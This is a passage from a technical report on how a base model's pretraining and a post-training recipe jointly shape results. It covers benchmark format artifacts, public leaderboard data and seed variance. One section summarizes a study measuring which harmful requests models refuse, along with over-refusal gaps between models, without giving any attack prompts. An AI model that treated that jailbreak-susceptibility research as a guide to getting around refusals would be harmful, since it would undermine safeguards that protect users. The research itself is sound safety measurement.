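
The choice of judge seems to matter much less. Lambert and colleagues had five models label the same 10,000 prompts and trained on each set of labels. The averages ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3, and the largest Llama 3.1 was almost as good a judge as GPT-4o.

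The usefulness of a fixed set of responses can depend on the strength of the model trained on it. Replacing UltraFeedback with the final Tülu 3 preference mix improved the smaller Llama by 1.8 points and the larger, 70-billion-parameter one by 3.3. The researchers suspect that most of the models that wrote UltraFeedback's responses were weaker than the larger Llama, so it would have little to learn from them.

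The choice of datasets also reflects the first base, though less visibly. The researchers began from a Llama model trained on the previous Tülu data, looked for skills on which it lagged, and added or removed datasets until the scores improved. They also ran most of the preference experiments on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. They may therefore have dropped datasets that Llama didn't need but another base would have benefited from. The failed attempt to cut the multilingual data from OLMo 2's mix suggests that the selection wasn't too specific to Llama, but it tested only one kind of data.

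### When the base model has already had part of the recipe

Mid-training can give a base model part of a recipe before post-training begins. Flan made up 16.6% of the text in the mid-training mix for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and it also supplies about 90,000 of Tülu 3's SFT prompts. Another 20.8% of the mix was mathematics, nearly all of it synthetic. The mix also included GSM8K training problems, which are used again in the reinforcement learning stage.

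A small amount of this material has a large effect on the starting score. Walsh and colleagues took the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model at the end of its main pretraining and trained it on 576 million more tokens, about a third of them mathematics. Its score on 200 GSM8K questions rose from 28.5% to 63.5%. The added text was about 1/7,000 the size of the model's earlier training data. Whether OLMo 2 counts as weak or strong at school mathematics before post-training therefore depends on which checkpoint the developer calls the base.

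The form of the exercises mattered as much as their content. The model's score fell to 25.0% when it trained on synthetic problems with solutions written as code, but reached 65.5% when it trained on a version rewritten in ordinary language. So mid-training probably helps in part by teaching the model to write solutions in a way that suits the test, which SFT also teaches.

This affects how to read a comparison between families. A base model that has had such exercises starts higher and may gain less from SFT than one without them, although both may end at the same level. Researchers can check this with OLMo 2 by applying the recipe to the checkpoints from before and after mid-training, but not with Llama or Qwen, because Meta and Alibaba have not released the equivalent checkpoints.

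### Starting scores that are too low

A recipe's measured gain is reliable only if the base model's score before training is reliable. If that score is too low because the base model handled the test format poorly, training that only teaches the format looks like an improvement in ability.

Chandak and colleagues examined seven widely shared 2025 papers on reinforcement learning, including the one on random rewards, one on training with a single example and three that reward the model's own confidence. Most of them reported scores before training that were well below those in Alibaba's own releases or in independent evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the properly tested starting model. Chandak and colleagues point to faults that can be fixed without training, such as the wrong prompt format, a program that misses correct answers, an unsuitable sampling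 temperature, a shorter output limit or a lack of worked examples.

The random-reward experiment shows how much depends on this. Shao and colleagues' starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 was 49.4%, but an independent evaluation gave 64.3%, and the Fudan group's test without the chat template gave 72.2%. Subtracting each of these from the same final scores gives very different gains:

| Starting score | Gain, correct rewards | Gain, random rewards | Gain, format rewards |
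|---|---|---|---|
| 49.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| 64.3 | 14.2 | 6.5 | −1.1 |
| 72.2 | 6.3 | −1.4 | −9.0 |

The gain from random rewards disappears when it is measured from the highest starting score. The last row is too harsh, however, because it compares the best prompt before training with whatever prompt the researchers used afterwards, and the trained model might also do better with a different one. Chandak and colleagues similarly concede that some of Alibaba's figures come from prompts with worked examples, while the trained models had none. They reply that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat an improvement that needs no training. That is a fair standard for a claim about reasoning, but a developer who needs a model that works without examples might still value the gain.

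For comparisons between base models, the more serious problem is that a bad format doesn't hurt them equally. Let $h$ be the number of points that a model loses to the test format. The measured gain is then

$$\text{measured gain} = \text{real gain} + (h_{\text{before}} - h_{\text{after}})$$

and if training removes the loss entirely, the whole of $h_{\text{before}}$ shows up as improvement. On the Fudan group's figures, the template cost Qwen2.5-Math-7B 21.6 points and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 4.8. A recipe that taught both models nothing except to cope with the template would therefore appear to help Qwen by 16.8 points more than Llama. That would look like an interaction between recipe and base model, and a reader might well put it down to Qwen's mathematical pretraining.

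Gains measured between later stages of post-training are safer to interpret, because the model has already learned the format. After SFT and DPO, reinforcement learning added 3.3 points to the smaller Tülu 3's GSM8K score. That gain is small compared with those in papers that train a base model directly, but much less of it can come from learning the format.

Even finished models lose points this way. On DROP, a reading test, Lambert and colleagues measured 54.4 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and 34.2 for the 72-billion-parameter version. That gap is poor evidence that the larger model reads worse. The researchers attribute many of the lowest scores in their tables to models that didn't follow the format of the worked examples or got stuck repeating themselves.

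A similar slip may have decided one comparison in the OLMo 2 paper. The post-trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 averaged 42.7 over the ten tests and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 averaged 41.7, although Qwen's base model had scored well above OLMo 2's. But the instruction-tuned Qwen scored only 13.4 on DROP, while its base model scored 36.4 on a slightly different version of the test. If it had kept the base model's score, it would have averaged about 44 and finished ahead of OLMo 2.

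### An identical recipe or an equal search

Faced with all these adjustments, a researcher can either forbid them or allow every base model the same number. Write $S(b, r)$ for the score of base $b$ after recipe $r$. The first design compares

$$S(b_1, r) - S(b_2, r)$$

for one fixed recipe. The second tries $n$ recipes on each base and compares the best results,

$$\max_{r \in R_1} S(b_1, r) - \max_{r \in R_2} S(b_2, r)$$

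where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sets of recipes tried on each.

Using the same recipe on two bases shows how a result changes when only the base changes. This is the right design for testing whether a published finding holds on another model, or for comparing two bases that differ in one known respect, like Lu and colleagues' branches of a single pretraining run. But if someone tuned the recipe on $b_1$, that base has an advantage, and part of the gap reflects how far $b_2$ is from $b_1$.

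An equal search shows how far each base can get with a given amount of effort, which is closer to what Mao and colleagues call reachability and to what a developer choosing a base wants to know. It can't show how the two bases respond to the same treatment, because they no longer receive the same one. Researchers also have to choose the unit in which effort is equal, because a large model gets fewer trials than a small one in the same number of hours and uses more computing time for the same number of trials.

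The move from Llama to OLMo 2 was neither design. Llama got the long search for data, and OLMo 2 got a shorter search over settings, with three SFT learning rates at 7 billion parameters and five at 13 billion. The later comparison between the two families can't separate this difference in effort from a difference in pretraining. (Preference algorithms raise the same issue when their inventors tune one of them harder.)

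Automation makes an equal search more practical. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to design recipes for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen3. The program starts with the base model, a list of benchmarks and a time limit, but no training data. An agent first looks for datasets and writes a menu of choices for the data, the processing, the mixture of subjects and the training settings, which can include SFT or GRPO. It then proposes several combinations from the menu. A statistical model fitted to the results so far predicts how each combination would score in each subject, and the program uses these predictions to pick one to train. It records the scores and repeats the cycle until time runs out.

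The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding and tool use, and science and health. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the search raised the smaller Qwen3 model's average score to 41.1, while the best rival method reached 15.4. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, the larger Qwen3 model reached 53.8, compared with 40.8 for the best rival method. Because the agents differ, the 12.7-point difference between the two Qwen3 models can't be attributed to the larger base model.

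For the smaller model, two search methods that used the same agent on the same base ended 25.7 points apart. Even when each base gets an equal search, its score therefore depends on the search as well as the base model, and a poor search can make a good base look unresponsive. Liu and colleagues list Alibaba's own instruction-tuned models only as reference points, because their post-training budgets were not comparable. The same caution applies to comparing a home-made recipe on one base with the developer's version of another.

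Both designs can mislead if the researcher tunes and reports on the same tests. After DPO, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 went through extra rounds of reinforcement learning that targeted GSM8K and MATH. Its average score rose from 62.0 to 63.4 on the development tests but fell from 35.5 to 35.2 on a second set of tests that the developers had not used for tuning. Liu and colleagues' search uses the target benchmarks to guide the choice of recipe, so the winner may partly suit those benchmarks rather than the underlying skills.

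Researchers can also combine the two designs by searching for a recipe for each base separately, then training each base with the recipe found for the other. If each base still does better with its own recipe, the bases need different recipes. If one recipe does better on both, the searches differed in luck or quality.

### A checklist for moving a recipe

- Before training, run some sample text through the base model's tokenizer and the training code's tokenizer, and compare the pieces.
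- Score every model before and after training with the same few prompts, including a bare question, worked examples and the official template. Choose the prompt on questions outside the test.
- Count the answers that the length limit cuts off and those that the scoring program can't read, for each base separately.
- List every part of the recipe that changed between bases, including the software, and how many alternatives each base got.
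- Run the original recipe unchanged at least once, even if a tuned version follows.
- Where the model writes some of its own training data, also train it once on the data from the other base.
- Say what instruction data and exercises the base model had in mid-training, and include an earlier checkpoint if one exists.
- Keep a final set of tests that played no part in the search, written after the models' training data ends, so that contamination can't account for the gains.

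## What can public leaderboards of fine-tuned models show?

Searching equally hard for a good recipe on every base model is expensive, but hobbyists and companies have already tried many recipes in public. They have uploaded thousands of fine-tuned models to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and listed the base model for many of them. Scores for all these models on the same tests seem to form a table of base models by recipes, much larger than any laboratory could afford to fill. The base models are scored too, so the table also seems to include a column for the models before fine-tuning.

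### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard is the best-known collection of such scores. According to *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*, a Hugging Face team tried to reproduce published results and found it nearly impossible because developers reported scores without the code behind them. The team therefore set up a site that tested every model on the same questions in the same order. The first version averaged scores on six tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, and covered about 7,400 models.

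The second version opened in June 2024. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the old tests had become too easy, some models had been trained on test problems or close copies, and some tests contained errors. The new tests included MMLU-Pro, GPQA and the hardest MATH problems. In March 2025 burtenshaw announced on the site that the leaderboard was retired, but the data are still public. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* holds a table of about 7,260 entries from the first version, the second version has a similar table, and separate files give individual models' answers to each question.

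Leaderboard records contain little information about post-training recipes. Hugging Face's *How to submit models on the Open LLM Leaderboard* lists five types of model: pretrained, continuously pretrained, fine-tuned on a specialised subject, chat and merged. A model trained only with SFT and one also trained with DPO both count as "chat". The labels are also rough. In *Re-labelling models to separate different kinds of fine-tuning*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a volunteer describes assigning types by checking whether a model's description mentions following instructions. In *Update model types*, another Hugging Face discussion, the maintainer of a similar Italian leaderboard wrote that he couldn't tell what kind of training some models had been through.

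The second version's table also has a column for the base model, but it isn't always usable. One public copy lists a model named after Mistral-7B-v0.1 as its own base. Another gives the base of "qwen-2.5-3B-merge-test" as "Removed".

### Splitting the scores

With a good table, a researcher could fit the equation

$$y_i = \mu + B_{b(i)} + R_{r(i)} + I_{b(i),\,r(i)} + e_i$$

where $y_i$ is the score of model $i$ and $\mu$ is the overall average. $B$ is the effect of the model's base, $R$ the effect of its recipe, $I$ their interaction, and $e_i$ whatever is left, such as the luck of the seed. The variance of each term, divided by the variance of the scores, is that term's share of the variation. The distillation study with eleven teachers and five students splits cleanly in this way, because the researchers trained every student on every teacher's answers.

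Most recipes on a leaderboard are one developer's private mixture, used on one base. Without results for the same recipe on other bases, we can't separate $R$ from $I$.

No published study appears to have split leaderboard scores into a share due to the base model and a share due to the post-training recipe, but several have done similar analyses.

*How Many Parameters Does it Take to Change a Light Bulb?* comes nearest with actual scores. *How Many Parameters Does it Take to Change a Light Bulb?* (2024) tested models on conversational games and pointed out that several models tuned from one base make a "natural experiment" on tuning methods. The study covers five models derived from Mistral 7B and four from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2:

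| Base model | Tuned models | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 6.6 | 23.6 | 14.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4 | 0.8 | 21.5 | 13.1 |

If we fit the equation to these nine scores with only the base as a factor, the base accounts for about 1% of the variation. This doesn't show that bases hardly matter, because one base has ten times as many parameters as the other and no recipe appears on both. The remaining 99% therefore mixes recipe, interaction and chance. The averages also depend heavily on one model. Without Meta's own chat model, which scored 0.8, the Llama average would be 17.2, ahead of Mistral. The table is better evidence that tuning matters a lot, since even three versions from one project, OpenChat, ranged from 17.1 to 23.6.

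In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran a regression on the leaderboard models' shared mistakes instead of their scores. For 349 models from the second version, they measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average rate over all pairs was 0.42, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. The rate was 0.076 higher for two models with the same architecture than for other pairs, and 0.066 higher for two from the same company. It was about 0.05 higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, even if they had nothing else in common. All the predictors together explained 34% of the variation between pairs.

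That regression has no term for the post-training recipe. Sharing a company is a partial proxy for sharing a recipe, since a company tends to reuse its post-training, but it may also reuse its pretraining corpus. Architecture is also only a rough proxy for the base model. The leaderboard labels both a 12-billion-parameter model and a 22-billion-parameter model as Mistral, and models of such different sizes can't have started from the same weights.

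*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) measured how closely pairs of models agree on which questions they get right. In the first version of the leaderboard, the median correlation was 0.71 within "families" (models with the same uploader, base and series name) and 0.50 between models from different providers. Members of a family share most of their recipe as well as their base, so both contribute to the gap.

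The comparison of base models with the same developers' instruction-tuned versions is more useful, because post-training is the main difference within each pair. On another collection of test results, the correlation between the base and instruction-tuned versions was 0.65 for Llama 3 8B, 0.53 for Mistral 7B and 0.44 for Gemma 7B, compared with 0.33 to 0.50 between models from different providers. So Google's post-training seems to have changed which questions Gemma gets right about as much as switching to another company's model would have.

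Two other studies bear on the question less directly. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) fitted one scaling law to about 100 public models and found that model families differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into ability. That is a kind of base effect. But the post-training interventions named in the abstract, chain-of-thought and self-consistency, change how a model is prompted and sampled, not how it is trained. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that related models resemble each other in traits such as licences, languages and documentation. It does not measure how much of the variation in test scores comes from the base model.

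### How selection creates or hides a base effect

Developers choose which base to tune, and that choice can distort the averages even if every score is accurate. Suppose there are only two recipes, a careful one and a crude one, and 100 people tune each base. The numbers here are invented:

| | Score with careful recipe | Score with crude recipe | Share using careful recipe | Average on the leaderboard |
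|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Case 1:* Base A | 70 | 50 | 80% | 66 |
| *Case 1:* Base B | 70 | 50 | 20% | 54 |
| *Case 2:* Base A | 80 | 60 | 25% | 65 |
| *Case 2:* Base B | 70 | 50 | 75% | 65 |

In case 1 the two bases are equally good, but experienced developers prefer A, so A appears to be 12 points better. A regression on the base alone "explains" 36% of the variation, even though the base has no effect. The recipe alone would explain 100%, and the two shares add up to 136% because the careful recipe and base A tend to occur together. In case 2 base A really is 10 points better, but beginners tend to choose it, so the averages don't show the advantage. A regression that included the recipe would get both cases right, but it couldn't be run from the leaderboard's data, because the leaderboard would label all 400 models "chat".

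The problem is worse if developers know which recipe suits which base. In the invented table near the start of this report, recipe 1 brings base A to 70 and recipe 2 brings base B to 65, while the other two pairings end at 55. Developers who knew this would submit only the two better pairings. The leaderboard would then show 70 and 65, and the gap could come from the base or the recipe. Readers couldn't calculate the 25-point interaction without the two missing scores.

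Popular base models also have an advantage, because readers tend to judge a base by its best fine-tuned model, and more attempts give a higher best score by luck alone. If the fine-tuned versions of two bases have the same average score and a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 100 versions of one will beat the best of 10 versions of the other by nearly 3 points on average.

The same inflation occurs when a developer tests many versions privately and submits only the best. It is smaller when the versions are near-copies. Yang and Chen calculate that the lead of the best of 27 related versions must meet the same threshold as the lead of the best of 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how similar the 27 are.

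Keeping only high-scoring models shrinks the measured differences between bases. If three recipes take base A to 50, 60 and 70 and base B to 40, 50 and 60, A is 10 points better with every recipe. Among the models that score at least 60, A averages 65 and B averages 60, a difference of only 5 points. Kim and colleagues began with the 500 most accurate models and then kept at most five from each individual fine-tuner, so anyone reusing their sample to compare bases would face this problem.

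### Merges, long family trees and tests that misread answers

A merged model combines the weights of several finished models, often without further training. It therefore has several parents, each with its own recipe, and doesn't belong in any single cell of the table. Hugging Face's *FAQ* warns that merged models can do better on tests without being better in real use. Some entries near the top of the leaderboard's first version came from more than 20 successive rounds of tuning and merging. If many of these entries share a strong ancestor, the regression counts its recipe many times because it treats the descendants as independent evidence.

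Such chains also occur outside leaderboards. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7% of Hugging Face downloads go to models that have been modified at least twice. Its researchers had to recruit four annotators to collect details missing from the models' documentation.

Some developers also tuned their models towards the tests. Certain instruction datasets included GSM8K and TruthfulQA problems, so both post-training and pretraining contaminated the scores. Hugging Face let users flag models trained on test data, but users had to notice the contamination first.

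Scoring errors can look like properties of a base model. In the first version of the leaderboard, the GSM8K test cut off answers at a colon. Several models scored zero as a result, mostly ones from the developer 01-ai, whose models later did decently on harder mathematics problems. A model that would otherwise have scored 60 on GSM8K loses 10 points from its six-test average. A regression would have attributed much of that loss to 01-ai's pretraining.

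The second version had a similar fault. According to tairc's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions in February 2025 because the scoring program had rejected correct MATH answers in unexpected formats. The average on that test rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. Submitters could also choose whether Hugging Face tested their model with its chat template. Using the template was enough to lower Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by more than 20 points.

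Small differences in rank mean almost nothing. Yang and Chen compared 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the first version and found that 391 of the gaps were too small to distinguish from chance in the choice of questions. Averaging over many models reduces this noise but not the biases described above. Rankings also depend on how the tests are combined. When *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) replaced the plain average with a score for what the tests have in common, the top models stayed in place, but the middle of the ranking could change a good deal.

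### Finding interactions to test

The leaderboard is more useful for choosing experiments than for replacing them. A researcher could look for a dataset or method that one team applied to several base models, subtract each base model's score from its fine-tuned version's score, and see whether the gains differ in size or sign. One team's recipes are likely to be more alike than those of two random entries labelled "chat". The researcher could then check the files of individual answers to see whether a low score comes from wrong answers or from a format that the scoring program couldn't read.

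A good first comparison is between a pretrained model and its official tuned counterpart. On the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, Llama 3 70B scored 19.67 on GPQA before tuning and 4.92 as Llama 3 70B Instruct. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's extensive tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge. The scores alone aren't enough to tell, because the two models also handle the test format differently. A useful next step would be to apply one public recipe to both Llama and another base model and compare how much each one's score drops.

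Controlled experiments can show large interactions between base model and recipe. *Augur* (2026) used one recipe and one dataset to train several models to predict how a product or policy change would turn out, and tested each model before and after training on the same 50 cases. Llama 3 8B Instruct gained 44 points, while the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost 40. With 50 cases, the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. Llama also started at about 16%, below the 20% expected from guessing among the five possible answers, so part of its gain may come from learning to use those answers properly.

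*LoRA Land* (2024) fills in a larger table, with ten base models each fine-tuned on 31 tasks, and lists each of the 310 scores beside the gain over the untuned base. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the average over the ten bases rose from 63.5% to 82.3%, and the gap between the best and the average model narrowed from 12.9 to 8.6 points. Because every base was fine-tuned on every task, these figures can't be the result of which bases people chose to fine-tune. The columns are tasks, so the table shows which bases adapt well to which tasks, but not how competing recipes for the same task would rank on each base.

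## How many base models and seeds does a comparison need?

*LoRA Land* compared ten base models on the same 31 tasks, but each of the ten, like almost every base model discussed so far, came from a single pretraining run. If Meta pretrained Llama again on the same corpus, it would get a different model, because the new run would start from different random weights and use the text in a different order. Part of any gap between one Llama and one Qwen may therefore come from chance. Repeating the post-training with new seeds can't show how large that part is, since every repeat starts from the same base model.

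Two earlier projects pretrained the same model many times to measure how much results vary with the pretraining seed. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of Google's BERT and found that a measure of gender bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained ten copies of each of five small Pythia models. Accuracy hardly varied between copies of the same model, but two copies agreed only moderately on individual answers (a kappa of about 0.5).

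### Three pretraining runs for each corpus

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, extended this approach to models that have learned to refuse. They started with DataDecide, a public collection of 1-billion-parameter models with three pretraining runs on each of 25 corpora, which differ in source, filtering and mixing. They put all 75 base models through the SFT and DPO stages of Tülu 3 twice, using seeds that changed only the order of the training examples. Each of the resulting 150 models answered the same harmful requests 20 times, and a classifier labelled every response as a refusal or not.

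They first asked whether two models refuse the same requests, by correlating the refusal rates for each request across a pair of models. With only 20 responses per request the rates are noisy, so even identical models would not correlate perfectly. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the raw correlation $r$ by

$$\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}$$

where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ measure how well each model's rates agree with themselves across two halves of its responses. On one corpus, for example, a raw correlation of 0.930 and values of $\rho$ near 0.945 give a corrected correlation of 0.984.

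Over all 25 corpora, two models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984, two that shared only the corpus at 0.811, and two that shared neither at 0.779. The correlation therefore fell by 0.173 without a common run, and by only another 0.032 without a common corpus as well. The three kinds of pair ranked in this order for each corpus.

The corpus accounts for 49% of the variance in average refusal rate across models, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%, though the intervals are wide (12% to 70% for the corpus). On these figures, the corpus has a good deal of influence on how often a model refuses but little on which requests it refuses. A request-by-request comparison of two base models therefore mostly shows differences between two pretraining runs.

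Reusing the seed doesn't remove these differences. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and the same order of text. The runs still diverged from the first step because of small differences in how the GPUs carried out the arithmetic. After post-training, models from these reruns correlated at 0.844 with each other and with models from the original run. That is much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on that corpus than to the 0.985 for models that share a pretraining run. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the order of the text, made no measurable difference. Each pretraining run therefore counts as a separate sample, even if it reuses a seed.

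### Working out the standard error

Suppose a researcher wants to know the average refusal rate that a corpus produces, and has a few models to estimate it from. On the classifier's scale, the standard deviation is 3.5 percentage points between corpora, 2.7 between pretraining runs on one corpus ($\sigma_B$) and 2.1 between post-training seeds on one run ($\sigma_P$). With $n_B$ pretraining runs and $n_P$ post-training seeds for each, the standard error of the average is

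$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_B\,n_P}}$$

With one run and one seed, the error is $\sqrt{7.29 + 4.41}$, or about 3.4 points. Adding three more seeds to the same run, for four in total, reduces only the second term, and the error falls to $\sqrt{7.29 + 1.10}$, or about 2.9. Three runs with one seed each reduce both terms and give $\sqrt{11.7/3}$, or about 2.0.

| Pretraining runs | Post-training seeds per run | Models to post-train | Standard error (points) |
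|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 1.0 |

Adding pretraining runs helps more than adding seeds. Two post-trained models from different runs give a better estimate than four from the same run. With a single run, no number of seeds can bring the error below 2.7 points.

Chang and colleagues don't claim that results vary more across pretraining runs than across post-training seeds, because the interval for the difference between the two variances includes zero. The advice holds either way. For a fixed number $N$ of post-trained models, the second term under the root is $\sigma_P^2/N$ however the models are divided among pretraining runs, and the first term shrinks only when they come from more runs.

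A better objection to more pretraining runs is the compute they take. Pretraining one of these small models took about 745 GPU-hours, while post-training and testing it took about 32. The compute for one more pretraining run, tested with one seed, would instead cover about 24 more seeds on an existing base. But 25 seeds on one run still leave an error of 2.7 points, while two runs with one seed each bring it down to 2.4. If someone has already released several runs, as with DataDecide, researchers can use them without any more pretraining.

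A comparison between two corpora includes the error from each, so its standard error is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. With one model per corpus, it is about 4.9 points, the same size as a typical difference between two of the 25 corpora. Chang and colleagues found that comparing two corpora through one model each reversed the order given by all six models per corpus in 23.4% of cases. Among corpora at least 2 points apart, the order was still reversed in 14.8% of cases.

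A standard rule of thumb gives the number of runs needed to detect a difference of $D$ points four times out of five:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,(\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_P^2)}{D^2}$$

with one post-training seed per run. For a 5-point difference this comes to about eight runs on each corpus, more than twice what DataDecide provides. For a 10-point difference it comes to about two, although two runs are far too few to estimate the variances themselves, so this works only if someone has already measured them.

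### How far the figures carry over

The study covers models of up to 1 billion parameters, all with one Llama-style architecture and pretrained on 100 billion tokens, about a sixtieth as many as Olmo 3. The gap between models that share a pretraining run and models that share only a corpus also appeared at 150 and 300 million parameters, but nobody has repeated the measurement at the sizes that most other comparisons use. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project that pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times, using about 15,000 GPU-hours per run.

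The variances also apply only to one behaviour and one way of measuring it. The classifier misses many refusals, so it puts the average rate of compliance with harmful requests at 52.8%, while a check against human labels suggests about 27.8%. With a different classifier, the corpus's share of the variance drops from about half to 23%, and the pretraining run's share rises to 49%. On harmless prompts, the pretraining run accounts for 72% of the variance and the corpus for 12%. Chang and colleagues also cite work on BERT models in which a new fine-tuning seed changed more individual predictions than a new pretraining seed did.

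The figures for harmless prompts are the most relevant to the over-refusal experiments. A single model's standard error on those prompts is 4.5 points, so the difference between two single models has a standard error of about 6.4. Kim and Kim found a 12-point gap in over-refusal between Llama and Mistral after identical training. If 8-billion-parameter models vary as much from run to run as these small ones, that gap is a little under two standard errors, which is suggestive but not strong evidence of a difference between the two developers' pretraining. Under the same assumption, the 25-point gap that the Huawei group found between Qwen and Llama on OR-Bench is about four standard errors.

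Nearly all of the study also relies on a single post-training recipe. As a check, the researchers replaced the safety examples in the SFT data with the same number from other public collections and retrained the base models from three corpora. The shares of harmful requests that the models complied with, by the classifier's count, were:

| Pretraining corpus | Tülu 3 safety data | Other safety data | Change |
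|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, a filtered web corpus | 49% | 25% | −24 |
| Half DCLM, half Dolma | 52% | 38% | −14 |
| A quarter DCLM, the rest Dolma | 52% | 36% | −16 |

Changing the safety data moved the average by 14 to 24 points, far more than the 2.7 points between pretraining runs. The effect also seems to differ between corpora by 8 to 10 points, which would be an interaction between corpus and recipe. With each figure based on three base models, chance differences between post-training seeds would rarely produce a gap that large, but pretraining runs might differ in how they respond to the new data. Refusals of individual requests correlated at only 0.558 between two models from the same run with different safety data, compared with 0.811 between models from two different runs with the same safety data. The finding that the run matters more than the corpus therefore holds only while the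 recipe stays fixed.

### Why seeds of one base are not separate bases

Four post-training seeds on one base model produce four models that share whatever was unusual about that base, so they are not four independent observations. If the pretraining run happened to produce a base that refuses 3 points more than others from the same corpus, all four models will tend to refuse about 3 points more, and averaging them won't remove the difference.

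With the figures above, the standard deviation across the four models would be about 2.1 points. A researcher who treated the models as independent would report a standard error of $2.1/\sqrt{4}$, or about 1.05 points. The actual standard error of their mean, as an estimate of what the corpus produces, is 2.9 points, almost three times as large. The four models therefore give about as much information about the corpus as 1.4 independent models would.

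If a study has several fine-tuning seeds for each pretraining seed, Sellam and colleagues' statistical method averages over the fine-tuning seeds and then treats each pretraining seed as one observation. The cross-tuning experiment on cognitive biases had 12 fine-tuned models, three seeds for each of four combinations of base model and recipe, but this method would count only its two base models.

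Post-training seeds are still necessary, because without them we can't tell an effect of the recipe from luck in a single run. They matter especially for interactions, which combine four scores. Take two recipes on two base models, with one seed in each of the four cells. The quirks of each base cancel when we subtract one recipe's score from the other's, provided that they affect both recipes equally. The luck of the four post-training runs does not cancel but adds up, giving a standard error of

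$$\sqrt{4\,\sigma_P^2} = 2\sigma_P$$

or about 4.2 points on harmful requests and 3.8 on harmless ones. In Kim and Kim's experiment, the benefit of removing the apology from refusals differed between base models by at most 5 points, which is within the range that seeds alone could produce. Four seeds in every cell would halve this error. They would not show whether another pretraining run of the same model would respond to the two recipes in the same way.

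### What one Qwen and one Llama can show

Sellam and colleagues distinguish a trained model, which they call an artifact, from the procedure that produced it. One pretraining run each of Qwen and Llama can support a claim about the artifacts, such as that this Qwen checkpoint gains more from a given recipe than this Llama checkpoint does. Testing that claim requires several post-training seeds and enough test questions, but no more pretraining runs. A developer choosing between the two checkpoints needs to know only about the artifacts, because they will start from those exact weights.

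A claim about a pretraining procedure, such as that Alibaba's produces models that respond better to reinforcement learning, would need more than one pretraining run of each procedure compared. A single run gives no estimate of how much the result would vary if the developer pretrained the model again, and more post-training runs can't provide one. For this reason, Sellam and colleagues recommend interpreting comparisons with a single-run baseline conservatively.

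A very large gap between base models is less likely to be luck. Before mid-training, reinforcement learning raised the small Llama 3.2's MATH-500 score by 2.6 points and the small Qwen2.5's by 28.2. The difference between those gains is several times larger than any run-to-run variation described above, but that variation was in refusal rates and test accuracy. Nobody has measured how much the gain from reinforcement learning varies between pretraining runs on the same corpus, and it could vary more. In Mao and colleagues' scan of OLMo 2, two late checkpoints of a single run, 92 billion tokens apart, responded very differently to the same recipe.

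Repeated runs would show whether the gap between Qwen and Llama is stable, but not which of their many differences causes it. Testing whether mathematical pretraining makes base models respond better to post-training requires several corpora with a lot of mathematics and several with little. Qwen and Llama provide only one of each. DataDecide's 25 corpora are closer to the right design, although they weren't built to vary mathematics alone.

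### When some runs fail

The standard error describes how far an average may be off, but it is little help in judging how often a single run goes badly, which can matter more to someone who will run the recipe once. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) fine-tuned nine models, from BERT to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, to detect made-up answers to questions. It used four amounts of training data and repeated every combination 59 times, for 2,124 runs. A run counted as a failure if its balanced accuracy was below 70%, where guessing gives 50%.

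With 2,000 training examples, most runs of RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, reached about 97%, but 12 of the 59 fell below the bar. Almost no run scored near the average of 88.4%. Of the 36 combinations, 27 had an average above the bar, but 15 of those 27 fell below it in more than one run in ten. The random-reward runs on OLMo 2 split in the same way.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the probability of failure is a property of the whole recipe, including the base model and the training data, rather than of the base model alone. A table that crosses base models with recipes therefore needs a separate failure rate for each cell. Mistral 7B failed in 21% of runs under one group of settings and in 2% under another that trained for longer at a lower learning rate. BERT-base never failed in 59 runs on the original data, but the same procedure failed in 20 of 29 runs on a version of the task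 with dialogues.

Showing that a recipe rarely fails takes more runs than most studies make. If a recipe fails with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that $N$ runs all succeed is

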